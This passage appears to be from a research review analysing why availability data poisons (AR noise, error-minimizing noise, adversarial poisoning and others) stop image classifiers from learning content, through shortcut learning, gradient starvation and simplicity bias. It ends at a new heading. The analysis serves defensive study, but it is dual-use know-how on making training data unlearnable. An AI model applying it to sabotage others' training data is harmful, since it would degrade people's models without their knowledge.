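A logistic classifier with two features can show how an easy feature slows the learning of a harder one. Suppose every training image contains a content feature of strength $a_c$ and a shortcut of strength $a_s$, in perpendicular directions, and both always match the label $y=\pm1$. The classifier has one weight for each, $w_c$ and $w_s$. Its margin, the score multiplied by the label, is the sum of a content margin $c=a_cw_c$ and a shortcut margin $s=a_sw_s$, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-(c+s)})$.

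Gradient descent increases each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature and to the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label, which is $1/(1+e^{c+s})$. A margin is a weight times a strength, so the strength enters twice:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{a_c^2}{1+e^{c+s}},\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=\frac{a_s^2}{1+e^{c+s}}$$

Both features share the same shrinking error term, and it cancels when one equation is divided by the other:

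$$\frac{ds}{dc}=\frac{a_s^2}{a_c^2}$$

If both weights start at zero, the ratio of the margins therefore stays constant throughout training. If the shortcut is three times as strong as the content, its margin grows nine times as fast and makes up 90% of the total.

We can calculate the delay from the total margin $m=c+s$, which satisfies $m+e^m=1+(a_c^2+a_s^2)\,t$. With $a_c=1$ and $a_s=3$, the total margin reaches 5 at about $t=15$. The classifier then assigns 99.3% probability to its training labels, but the content margin is only 0.5. Without the shortcut, the content margin would have been 2.6 at the same time. With the shortcut, reaching that margin would take more than 20 billion units of time, because the classifier has almost no errors left to learn from.

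A content margin of 0.5 is small but positive, so in this idealized case the classifier would still get every clean image right. Real images also vary by chance along the shortcut direction, and the large shortcut weight magnifies that variation. In the example, $w_s$ is 1.5, so if clean images vary along the shortcut with a standard deviation of 1, this adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to the score. With a content margin of only 0.5, accuracy drops to about 63%.

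Depth makes the split more unequal. Suppose that each weight is the product of two equal layer weights, $w=v^2$, as in a very small two-layer linear network. Each margin then grows in proportion to its own size:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{4a_c\,c}{1+e^{c+s}},\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=\frac{4a_s\,s}{1+e^{c+s}}$$

With the same strengths as before, the shortcut margin grows by a factor of $g^3$ in the time the content margin grows by a factor of $g$. If both start at 0.01, the shortcut makes up about 98% of the total margin when that total reaches 5.

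The content margin never shrinks in either version of the model, so the model can account for a network that learns little content, but not for one whose clean accuracy rises to 57% and then collapses. For adversarial poisoning, the wrong-class features that Fowl and colleagues described may explain the collapse, because relying on them would override whatever content the network learned earlier.

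### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a network with one hidden ReLU layer and two features of equal strength, of which one appears in every image of a class and the other in only a fraction $\lambda$ of them. Both are absent from the other class. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that when the network gives the common feature a probability of $1-\delta$, its confidence in an image with only the rare feature is at most

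$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{\lambda}}$$

If the rare feature appears in a tenth of the images, a network that is 99.99% confident in the class when it sees the common feature is at most 72% confident when it sees the rare one, although both are perfect evidence for the class. An availability attack puts its signal in every training image, while a content feature such as a visible wheel appears in only some photographs of cars. The perturbation may therefore have an advantage in frequency as well as strength.

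Their experiment looks much like an availability attack with a visible perturbation. They brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a training set, then trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and on test images altered in the same way. On unaltered test images, its accuracy was 43.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They describe the trained network by its response $z_j^*$ to each feature $j$, and a feature's strength $s_j$ by a singular value of the matrix that links the network's parameters to its outputs. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

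$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

so that making the first feature stronger weakens the final response to the second. They prove that this happens for two classes and two overlapping features when the first feature is the stronger one. The proof treats a very wide network as linear in its parameters and includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Unlike the logistic example, it concerns the end of training, so starvation is not just a delay that patience would cure.

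In one experiment, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units learns to classify points in a plane. When the two classes overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the classes are just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, it relies on the horizontal coordinate and ignores the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, a different optimizer and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

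Pezeshki and colleagues restored it by penalizing large outputs instead of large weights. This would not help in the two-feature model above, because every image contains both features in the same proportion, so a penalty on the output slows the learning of both equally. An availability attack also perturbs every image, so it may be closer to the two-feature model than to the case they studied.

### How an invisible change can be a strong feature

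A perturbation that nobody can see can still be strong, because a linear score adds up evidence from the entire image, whereas a person looks for differences in particular places.

Suppose a pattern changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or 0.031, in a direction that depends on the class. Pixel values in this dataset typically vary by about 0.25 around their average, so the signal at any single pixel is about an eighth the size of the natural variation. A classifier can add up all the values using a weight vector of length 1 whose entries have equal size and the same signs as the pattern. The pattern's contributions then all have the same sign and add up to $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. If the natural variation were independent from pixel to pixel, most of it would cancel in the sum and its standard deviation would stay at 0.25. The signal would then be about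 seven times as large as the variation.

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be bright or dark together, so photographs vary much more in overall brightness and colour than in fine patterns. This makes a uniform tint harder to distinguish from natural variation, which is probably another reason why the one-region poison was so weak. Fine patterns are easier to distinguish, but a convolutional network trained with random crops has trouble using them if they are too irregular. Patterns with 4 or 16 regions may work well because they are a compromise between a uniform tint and a fine pattern, but nobody has tested this directly.

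### Controlled experiments on simplicity bias

Several groups have studied the same kind of competition with features they could control exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and those in the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, and GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

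To find out whether trained networks used the photograph half or the digit half of each image, researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs had almost no effect on the outputs of four different architectures. Replacing the digits made the outputs unrelated to the labels, which showed that the networks relied entirely on the digits.

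Shah and colleagues got the same result with artificial data, which let them define simplicity precisely as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A "linear" coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate along five intervals, so separating them takes four cuts. When the data had one linear coordinate and 249 of the 5-slab type, fully connected networks used only the linear one.

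They then made the simple feature less predictive than the others by adding noise to the linear coordinate, so that it could predict the label at most 95% of the time, while each 7-slab coordinate still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear coordinate alone and reached about 95% test accuracy, although they had reached 100% when the data lacked that coordinate. The preference for simplicity reduced accuracy even on test data from the training distribution.

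Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of shapes with different colours and textures, passed them through untrained networks, and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of the upper layers. The classifier identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. When they trained AlexNet or ResNet-50 on data in which two of these features both predicted the label, the trained network mainly represented the one that had been easier to read from the untrained network. When those two features were colour and shape, training made shape harder to read from some layers of AlexNet than it had been before.

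In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which requires an XOR that a linear layer cannot compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. A five-layer network relied on it as long as the easy feature was a poor predictor, but preferred the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time. The experiment used only 256 training examples, and the network's preference might change with more data.

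Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that compete in these experiments: a feature's predictivity, which is how often it matches the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated two correlated features, gave the core feature a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut a lower or equal one, and embedded both in 100 input dimensions. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant, to represent a feature that is larger or appears in more places.

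They measured how closely the network's decisions followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the same measure for a statistically optimal classifier. Networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive and, with enough amplification, even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with depth, as in the two-layer version of the model above, and was stronger with ReLU or Tanh activations than in a linear network.

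They found a related bias in ResNet-18. When images contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, and each colour gave evidence about the label, the network relied more on the object that covered more pixels. A faint perturbation over a whole photograph may work for a similar reason, since its strength also comes from the number of pixels it covers.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are nearly unbiased. This differs from the logistic example because the result depends on how reliable the features are. If the features are sometimes wrong and no boundary separates the classes, logistic loss has one best solution. Making a feature ten times larger then makes its weight ten times smaller, and a fully trained linear classifier makes the same predictions as before. If a feature always matches the label, the loss has no minimum, the weights keep growing, and the larger feature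 keeps its larger share of the margin. An availability attack with linearly separable noise puts a linear classifier much closer to the second situation.

They also prove that very wide two-layer networks have an availability bias with a ReLU activation but not with a linear one. The ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's availability and $\mu_i$ is the distance of the class averages from zero along that feature. A large $a_i$ can thus make up for a small $\mu_i$. However, the proof relies on an approximation of the ReLU network, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The theorem therefore gives little information about how large the bias would be in practice.

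Availability and predictivity may also be harder to separate than this framework implies. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability with the neural tangent kernel and found that a shortcut's score rose when its correlation with the true label rose. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

### What counts as simple

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier experiments used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. There is also no agreed definition of a simple feature, and the features an attack adds can be simple under one proposed definition but not under another.

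The most precise measure of a feature's simplicity is Shah and colleagues' count of the linear pieces needed to separate the classes with it. This measure fits LSP and most optimized noise, but AR noise is an effective attack even though it isn't simple in this sense. Random class-wise Gaussian patterns are simple by this measure and still do little harm on CIFAR-100.

"Low-frequency" can describe a function or an image. According to the review in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), Rahaman and others showed that networks learn low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes, before high-frequency ones. The low-frequency poisons of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues test a different idea, that networks prefer smooth images. A linear classifier is a very smooth function of its input even if its weights look like random noise, so a smooth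 function need not involve a smooth image. Image smoothness is a poor criterion in any case, since the low-frequency poisons left peak accuracies between 43% and 76%, while the one-pixel shortcut works well even though its change is as abrupt as possible.

A third candidate is the number of layers a network needs to extract the feature. This fits AR noise, which becomes linearly separable after one convolutional layer with ReLU and pooling. It also fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding, because a feature that needs little processing is likely to be readable from an untrained network. Their method would make a good test for availability attacks. One could pass each attack's perturbed images through an untrained ResNet-18, fit a linear classifier to the activations, and check whether the classifier's accuracy predicts how much damage the attack does. This measure can be computed before anyone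 knows whether the attack works, and it depends on the architecture under attack.

The last candidate is a short description. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) applies this idea to functions of binary inputs, using a complexity measure from data compression. In this setting, networks favour functions with short descriptions, but the preference disappears with some unusual activation functions and settings, so not every neural network has it.

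Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which feature a network will choose. They treat training as an attempt to send the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then corrects its predictions, which takes $D(p)$ extra bits per label on average. For $N$ training examples, the total is

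$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

apart from a term that is the same for every model. A shortcut usually has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. Content wins when the savings on the labels pay for the longer description, which happens once

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{content}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{content}}}$$

If the content model takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch to it happens at 10,000 examples. The perturbation in a typical availability attack predicts every training label, so $D_{\text{shortcut}}$ is zero and the switch never happens. On this account, collecting more data does not help as long as all of it carries the perturbation.

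Marty and colleagues also discuss the reverse case, where a misleading feature predicts the label very well but takes many bits to describe. A small dataset then protects the network from learning that feature. This may be why class-wise Gaussian noise, with 3,072 independent numbers per pattern, ruins training on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 or STL-10, which have a tenth as many images per class. AR noise needs only 24 numbers per class, and the one-pixel shortcut needs only 13 bits to pick one of 8,192 candidates.

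Experiments tested the compression account on digits with a misleading colour and a column of pixels that contained one of many watermarks. In the reported results, networks moved from one feature to another in the order the account predicts. However, the account describes only which feature a network ends up using, so it does not address a temporary peak in clean accuracy.

Description length also depends on the language used for the description. A short computer program with a random seed can generate all the Gaussian patterns, so in the most general sense they are as simple as AR noise. Marty and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring length relative to the learner, whose built-in assumptions give some models shorter descriptions than others. For a convolutional network, this comes close to measuring how hard the feature is to learn.

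None of these definitions includes the training procedure. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models shortcut bias with the mathematics of competing strategies in a population. It finds that training on the full dataset at each step and training on small random batches may lead to different stable outcomes. The analysis is coarse and leaves out specific model components, but it fits the finding that class-wise Gaussian noise works only with some optimizers and learning-rate schedules, while AR noise hardly depends on them. The training routine may matter only when the shortcut is just slightly easier to learn than the other features.

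### Availability attacks as experiments on simplicity bias

In the controlled experiments, the competing features are usually visible and often separate. The digit has its own half of the image, and the circle and square never overlap. The perturbation in an availability attack covers the same pixels as the content and is too faint to notice, so the network must extract it from a much larger signal. The network still learns the perturbation, and does so early for some attacks, which shows that a feature can be highly available to a network without being noticeable to a person. The content is also much richer than a coloured shape, yet ResNet-18 learns it well from clean data.

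The attacks are weaker evidence that a network will rely more on an easier feature even when it is the worse predictor. The experiments of Shah and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen, and Hermann and colleagues include such cases. In a typical attack, however, the perturbation matches the label on every training image, and content features are at best equally reliable. Using the perturbation is therefore statistically optimal given only the training images. Hermann and colleagues measure bias relative to an optimal classifier, so a network that relies wholly on such a perturbation may show no bias by their measure. A poison that gave 15% of the images the pattern of a wrong class would be a better test, because content would then predict the label more reliably than the perturbation.

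## What networks trained on poisoned data have learned

Several groups have tested poisoned networks directly to find out whether they rely only on the perturbations or have also learned useful content features.

### Moving perturbations to other images

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and then gave each photograph a perturbation drawn at random from the whole training set. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the label of the perturbation, not the photograph. A network that relied only on the perturbation would score 100%, while one that ignored it and recognized every photograph would score about 10%, because the photograph and the perturbation come from the same class one time in ten.

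The network scored 99.52% with AR noise, 96.60% with PIL, 94.10% with LSP and 88.96% with NTGA, but only 17.71% with REM, the robust version of error-minimizing noise. Liu and colleagues also count the original error-minimizing noise among the attacks with high scores. Tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao support this, since their network correctly labelled 99.98% of such perturbations without any image. Using photographs from the test set instead of the training set changed the results for AR, PIL, NTGA and REM by less than half a percentage point.

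The same networks did badly on their own training photographs when the noise was removed. Accuracy was 11.13% for AR, 22.42% for PIL, 31.33% for NTGA and 20.02% for REM, although each network had trained on perturbed versions of these photographs for 100 epochs. The networks had therefore not memorized the photographs either.

The idea that a network learns the perturbation fits AR, PIL, LSP, NTGA and ordinary error-minimizing noise, but in this simple form it doesn't fit REM. If the noise determines the answer for some images and the network guesses on the rest, REM's score of 17.71% means that its noise determines about 9% of the answers, compared with 88% for NTGA. A network trained on REM images doesn't recognize the photographs without their noise, or most of the noise when it is added to other photographs, so it probably relies on the combination of photograph and noise.

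One possible reason is that REM's surrogate is adversarially trained and so resists small changes to its input. Noise that lowers such a surrogate's loss may have to strengthen edges or shapes already in the photograph, and would then have little effect on a different photograph. Moving REM noise only between photographs that look alike would test this.

The results also show that how well a linear classifier fits the perturbations tells us little about what the trained network has learned. A linear classifier fits all REM perturbations but fewer than 40% of AR perturbations, yet the trained network almost always follows AR noise and rarely follows REM noise.

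Kim and Sandoval-Segura also ran the same test on three attacks besides AR. The table shows the percentage of photographs that ResNet-18 recognized. A network that relied only on the perturbation would score 100%, 0% and 10%.

| Perturbation added to the test image | Regions-4 | One-pixel shortcut | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own class | 99.99 | 86.33 | 93.17 |
| Next class | 0.25 | 0.86 | 6.38 |
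| Random class | 10.42 | 12.41 | 14.88 |

A perturbation from a randomly chosen class matches the photograph's true class in a tenth of cases. After subtracting these cases, the network still recognized about 4% of photographs with a pixel perturbation from the wrong class and 6% of those with a blur from the wrong class, compared with 0.5% for Regions-4. Either the network uses some of the photographs' content, or it sometimes mistakes one class's perturbation for another's.

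Kim and Sandoval-Segura take these results to mean that the networks learned a class perturbation "as opposed to any useful features from data". The experiment supports the claim that the networks learned the perturbation, but not the claim that they learned no useful features. It shows only whether noise or content determines the prediction when the two conflict, and a network could also have good content features that affect the prediction less than the noise does.

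In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested networks on images without the noise. A network trained on PIL images of all ten classes assigned most clean test images to a few classes, such as car, bird and truck, with little confidence, as one would expect if it relied on patterns that clean images lack. When they perturbed only the bird images, the network classified the other nine classes well but gave nearly random answers for clean birds. It must have learned features for wings, fur and sky from the other classes, but nothing in training pushed its last layer to connect them with the label "bird".

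### Perturbations that contain features of the wrong class

Adversarial poisoning is the hardest attack to explain by saying that networks learn noise instead of content. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so a network that ignores content should be right about 10% of the time, even if it chooses some classes more often than others. With 10,000 test images, this figure would typically vary by only 0.3 points by chance. Fowl and colleagues measured test accuracies of 6.25% for the untargeted attack and 7.25% for the targeted one, which are too far below 10% to be chance. These networks must have used the images' content and connected it with the wrong labels.

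Suppose the network misclassifies every test image for which it relies on misleading content and performs at chance on the rest, getting 10% of them right. An accuracy of 6.25% would then mean that it relies on misleading content for 37.5% of the test images. If it does better than chance on the rest, the share must be higher.

Liu and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether pushing accuracy below guessing makes an attack better. Some want accuracy to be as low as possible. Others, including Liu and colleagues, want it close to guessing, because a network that consistently maps one class to another has learned something about both. In their tests, self-ensemble protection (SEP), which computes its noise with several checkpoints from one training run, pushed ResNet-18's accuracy below guessing, to 8.94%.

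In 2019, Ilyas and others proposed an explanation for adversarial examples that also applies to poisoned data. They argued that networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class on clean images but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. To show this, they perturbed images toward a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the network classified clean images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained real features of the new class.

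Fowl and colleagues' relabelling experiment applies this test to a poison. The victim reached 75.69% accuracy on clean images, even though the visible content of almost every training image contradicted its new label. It must therefore have learned to recognize the classes largely from the noise.

In the targeted attack, the wrong labels follow a fixed permutation. Let $\pi(y)$ be the class toward which the attacker pushes images of class $y$. The victim then sees faint features of $\pi(y)$ with the label $y$. On a clean image of class $c$, which has the features of $c$ at full strength, it should therefore answer

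$$\hat{y}=\pi^{-1}(c)\neq c$$

A victim that relied entirely on these features would have an accuracy of 0%, and renaming its outputs would be enough to make it a good classifier. The actual victim had an accuracy of 7.25% and confused paired classes as expected, which suggests that it relied partly on these features.

Adversarial noise need not contain real features. Also in 2019, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about their target class. Each attack therefore needs its own relabelling test, and the poison of Fowl and colleagues passes it.

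A linear classifier fits all of the targeted perturbations and 91.5% of the untargeted ones, which seems to point to an artificial class signal instead. But the same pattern can be both, as in a small model with two classes $y=\pm1$. Each clean image has $n$ faint features with value $ya$ and one bold feature with value $yR$. The attacker cannot change the bold feature but shifts each faint one by $-yb$, where $b>a$. A linear classifier can separate these shifts perfectly.

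In the poisoned images, each faint feature has the value $-y(b-a)$, so it reliably points to the wrong class. If the victim gives each feature a weight equal to its average agreement with the label, the faint features get $-(b-a)$ and the bold one gets $R$. The victim's margin on a clean image is then

$$R^2-n\,a\,(b-a)$$

With 1,000 faint features, $a=0.01$ and $b=0.03$, the second term is 0.2, and the victim misclassifies clean images whenever $R$ is below about 0.45. LSP and AR noise use directions that have no meaning in clean images, so $a=0$ and the second term is zero. Such noise can reduce the victim to random guessing but cannot make it systematically wrong.

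Accuracy below chance and the relabelling experiment can distinguish $a=0$ from $a>0$, and both point to reversed content features. A linear fit of the perturbations cannot, because it never involves a clean image. A linear classifier fits only 62% to 82% of the perturbed images, so the victim needs more than a simple pixel pattern to fit nearly all of them, which also supports the reversed-features reading. Adversarial noise is still a shortcut in the broad sense, but it uses features that the photographs also contain.

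### Retraining the last layer

ResNet-18 turns an image into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer uses them to compute a score for each class. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a new last layer on clean images and keeps the other layers fixed. If accuracy rises, the features must contain information about the classes that the old last layer did not use properly.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 60 epochs on eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and saved the network after each epoch. For each saved network, they fitted a new linear classifier to its features on 5,000 clean training images, a tenth of the training set, and tested it on the clean test set. The table shows the best result over all epochs for ten of the attacks, next to the network's clean accuracy after ordinary training. The baseline uses features from an untrained network, because a linear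 classifier can learn something even from the features of a network with random weights.

| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training (%) | Best accuracy with a new last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning (targeted) | 7.96 | 69.99 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 66.79 |
| AR | 13.77 | 58.73 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 57.12 |
| Regions-4, class-wise | 10.32 | 48.09 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 47.70 |
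| LSP | 25.75 | 43.31 |
| REM | 26.86 | 41.02 |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 24.56 | 39.56 |
| Untrained network | – | 35.97 |
| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 14.49 | 34.09 |

With adversarial poisoning and NTGA, the features kept improving throughout training. The last saved network from adversarial poisoning reached nearly 70% accuracy with a new last layer, as one would expect if the noise contained real features with the wrong labels. With AR and class-wise random noise, the features were useful only in early epochs. The network began to learn content, then lost much of it as it came to rely on the synthetic noise.

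Gradient measurements by Liu and colleagues show when this change happens. They compared the weight updates a network would make for a batch of clean images and for the same images with noise. For AR, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.97 in each of the first four epochs, so the network learned much as it would have from clean data. The similarity fell to 0.34 in the fifth epoch and to about zero by the tenth.

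The similarity was already −0.12 in the first epoch for error-minimizing noise and 0.21 for LSP. Networks trained on these two attacks have little time to learn content before the noise dominates, which fits their low results with a new last layer. REM does not follow this pattern. Its similarity was 0.997 in the first epoch and 0.87 in the second, but its best features were only slightly better than untrained ones.

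For class-wise random noise, retraining the last layer may achieve little more than stopping training early. In the earlier experiments on learning speed, a network trained on very similar noise peaked at 66.58% clean accuracy with its original last layer, almost the same as the 66.79% here. The results for random noise and AR are therefore evidence about the order of learning, not evidence that the finished networks contain unused content features. NTGA is also weak evidence of unused features, because its network already classified 41% of clean images correctly before retraining. Only adversarial poisoning clearly produces a finished network that has useful features but classifies clean images poorly.

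At the other end, class-wise error-minimizing noise left features slightly worse than those of an untrained network. Because the network has to recognize only ten patterns, it may lose the variety that random weights provide. However, DFR tests only what a linear classifier can extract from the final features, so earlier layers might still hold useful information. Retraining the network from an earlier layer onward would show whether they do.

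Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also cite the loss of the new classifiers as further evidence of useful features. The loss was lower for every poisoned network than for the untrained one, including the network with only 34.09% accuracy. The comparison is weak because the untrained network's loss was 2.379, worse than the $\ln 10\approx2.303$ from giving every class the same probability. A classifier with 36% accuracy can have such a high loss only if it is far too confident when it is wrong. The lower losses may therefore reflect less overconfidence instead of better features.

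The high accuracies do not mean that a trainer would benefit from poisoned data, because anyone who has 5,000 clean images can also train a network on them from scratch. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 reached 69% to 71% when it trained only on the clean tenth of CIFAR-10. The best result with poisoned features is no higher, and better tuning may raise the from-scratch accuracy. The comparison with untrained features is still fair evidence about what the network learned, since both classifiers used the same number of clean images.

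The results also depend on the architecture. The next table gives the best accuracy with a new last layer for ResNet-18, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT).

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
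| NTGA | 57.12 | 56.03 | 61.24 | 60.53 |
| AR | 58.73 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 60.53 |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

Adversarial poisoning leaves good features in all four networks. AR noise does so in ResNet-18 and the transformer, but hardly at all in VGG-16, and in GoogLeNet the features are worse than before training. The phase in which ResNet-18 learns content from AR images is therefore not a general property of the attack. (The transformer's results for AR and NTGA are identical to two decimals, so one of them may be a copying error.)

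The trained transformer had better features than its untrained version under every attack, possibly because it learns the noise more slowly. GoogLeNet's high baseline may come from its 1,024 features per image, twice as many as ResNet-18 has.

Adversarial poisoning also stands out on other datasets. With a new last layer trained on 5,000 clean images, a ResNet-18 first trained on adversarially poisoned data reached 87.06% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 32.05% for an untrained network. It reached 44.37% compared with 8.13% on CIFAR-100, and 20.22% compared with 3.64% on the ImageNet subset. Networks trained on data from the other three attacks tested on SVHN did no better than an untrained network.

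### Do poisoned networks become more linear?

Liu and colleagues argue instead that the perturbations make a deep network behave more like a linear model, which has too little capacity to learn complex features. PIL is designed to have this effect, but they suggest that other attacks produce it as a side effect and that this effect may explain why all of them work.

To measure linearity, they use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes a test image in a single step:

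$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

FGSM moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, according to the gradient at the original image. In a linear model with two classes, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so this single step is the most harmful change of its size. In a strongly curved model, the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to how the loss changes a short distance away. Liu and colleagues therefore take a large drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of linear behaviour.

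A fully poisoned network has almost no accuracy to lose, so the measure is useful only for networks trained partly on clean data. The following table covers ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the images perturbed. It shows how many more percentage points of accuracy they lost under FGSM than networks trained only on clean images from a matching share of the data.

| Attack in training | $\epsilon$ = 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
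|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning | 25.44 | 24.51 | 13.24 | 1.38 |
| AR | 25.15 | 18.39 | 7.12 | 3.04 |
| NTGA | 17.50 | 21.10 | 16.00 | 10.50 |
| REM | 17.48 | 21.15 | 21.92 | 18.76 |
| PIL | 16.40 | 18.14 | 14.22 | 9.80 |
| LSP | 14.26 | 16.27 | 12.20 | 7.67 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 13.37 | 13.95 | 9.08 | 4.65 |
| SEP | 9.60 | 11.48 | 7.94 | 1.20 |

All the values are positive, so networks trained partly on poisoned data lost more accuracy in every case. The differences at 8/255 mean little, however, because the comparison networks had hardly any accuracy left (13.60% for PIL and 10.44% for adversarial poisoning). Under the same attack, the network trained on adversarial poison had 10.73%, slightly more than its comparison network. Its loss was 1.38 points larger only because it started 1.67 points higher.

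Unequal starting points also inflate the results for REM. Its network began at 89.03% and the comparison network at 81.87%, so 7.16 points of each value in that row come from the starting difference. Chance also affects the results. The comparison networks for PIL and adversarial poisoning both trained only on clean images, yet their losses at 1/255 differ by almost five points.

The pattern is less regular with smaller shares of poisoned data. Liu and colleagues write that all the attacks make networks substantially more vulnerable, particularly once the attacks perturb 30% of the data. But in their detailed results, the network trained with 30% adversarial poison lost slightly less accuracy than its comparison network at every step size.

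The larger problem is that FGSM measures fragility, and linearity is only one of the things that can affect it. Let $m(x)$ be the network's margin on an image, which is positive if the answer is right. A small FGSM step reduces it to about

$$m(x)-\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The answer changes if this becomes negative, so for small steps what matters is how steep the margin is compared with its size. Of two perfectly linear classifiers, one can be robust and the other fragile.

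A simpler reason to expect poisoned networks to be fragile is that they have learned to change their predictions in response to faint noise, and FGSM searches for faint noise that changes predictions. A network that relies on such a faint shortcut should be vulnerable whether or not it processes the shortcut linearly. The ranking at 1/255 fits this explanation better than the one based on linearity. AR and adversarial poisoning cause the largest extra losses, although their perturbed images are among the hardest for a linear classifier to fit. LSP and error-minimizing images are easy to fit but cause much smaller extra losses.

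Liu and colleagues report two more measurements that have the same weakness. They computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the input pixels, on clean test images. After PIL training, its average largest singular value rose from 69.03 to 72.76, and its average smallest rose from 0.334 to 0.799. The network became more sensitive to changes in the image, especially in directions that previously had little effect. A linear model's Jacobian is the same for every image, and average singular values cannot show whether this network's Jacobian is too.

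They also found that clean images of the same class produce more similar weight gradients in a poisoned network, with average cosine similarities mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 in a clean one. They interpret this as a loss of diverse features. But the clean network had trained on those images and made few errors on them, so its remaining gradients probably reflect the peculiarities of individual images. A poisoned network gets most of the images wrong, often by giving them the same few labels, and similar errors produce similar gradients.

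The swapping experiment is direct evidence against linearization for AR. AR noise $\delta$ and its negative $-\delta$ are equally likely within a class, which limits a linear classifier with ten classes to 55% accuracy on new noise. The limit also holds when the noise is added to a photograph $x$, because $x$ lies halfway between $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. But ResNet-18 identified the AR perturbation in 99.52% of cases, so it cannot have been close to a linear function of the pixels.

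Making a deep network linear would also not be enough to reduce its clean accuracy to about 10%, because the linear classifiers that Zhu and colleagues trained in their work on mutual information kept a clean accuracy above 30%.

A direct test would measure how far the network departs from a linear approximation. For an image $x$, a change $\delta$ and the network's Jacobian $J(x)$, one could compute

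$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-J(x)\,\delta\|}{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}$$

This ratio is zero for a linear network, however steep it is, and grows with curvature. Unlike FGSM accuracy, it can also be used on fully poisoned networks. Some of the changes should be as large as the attack's perturbations, since many networks are nearly linear close to a given image.

The claim that a poisoned network has only the capacity of a linear model also needs a broader test. One could fit a single linear function from pixels to the network's outputs and check how well it predicts those outputs on new perturbed images. If linearization explains PIL, this function should predict the outputs much better for a PIL-trained network than for one trained on clean data. It should predict them poorly for a network trained on AR images.

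## Removing the simple signal from poisoned images

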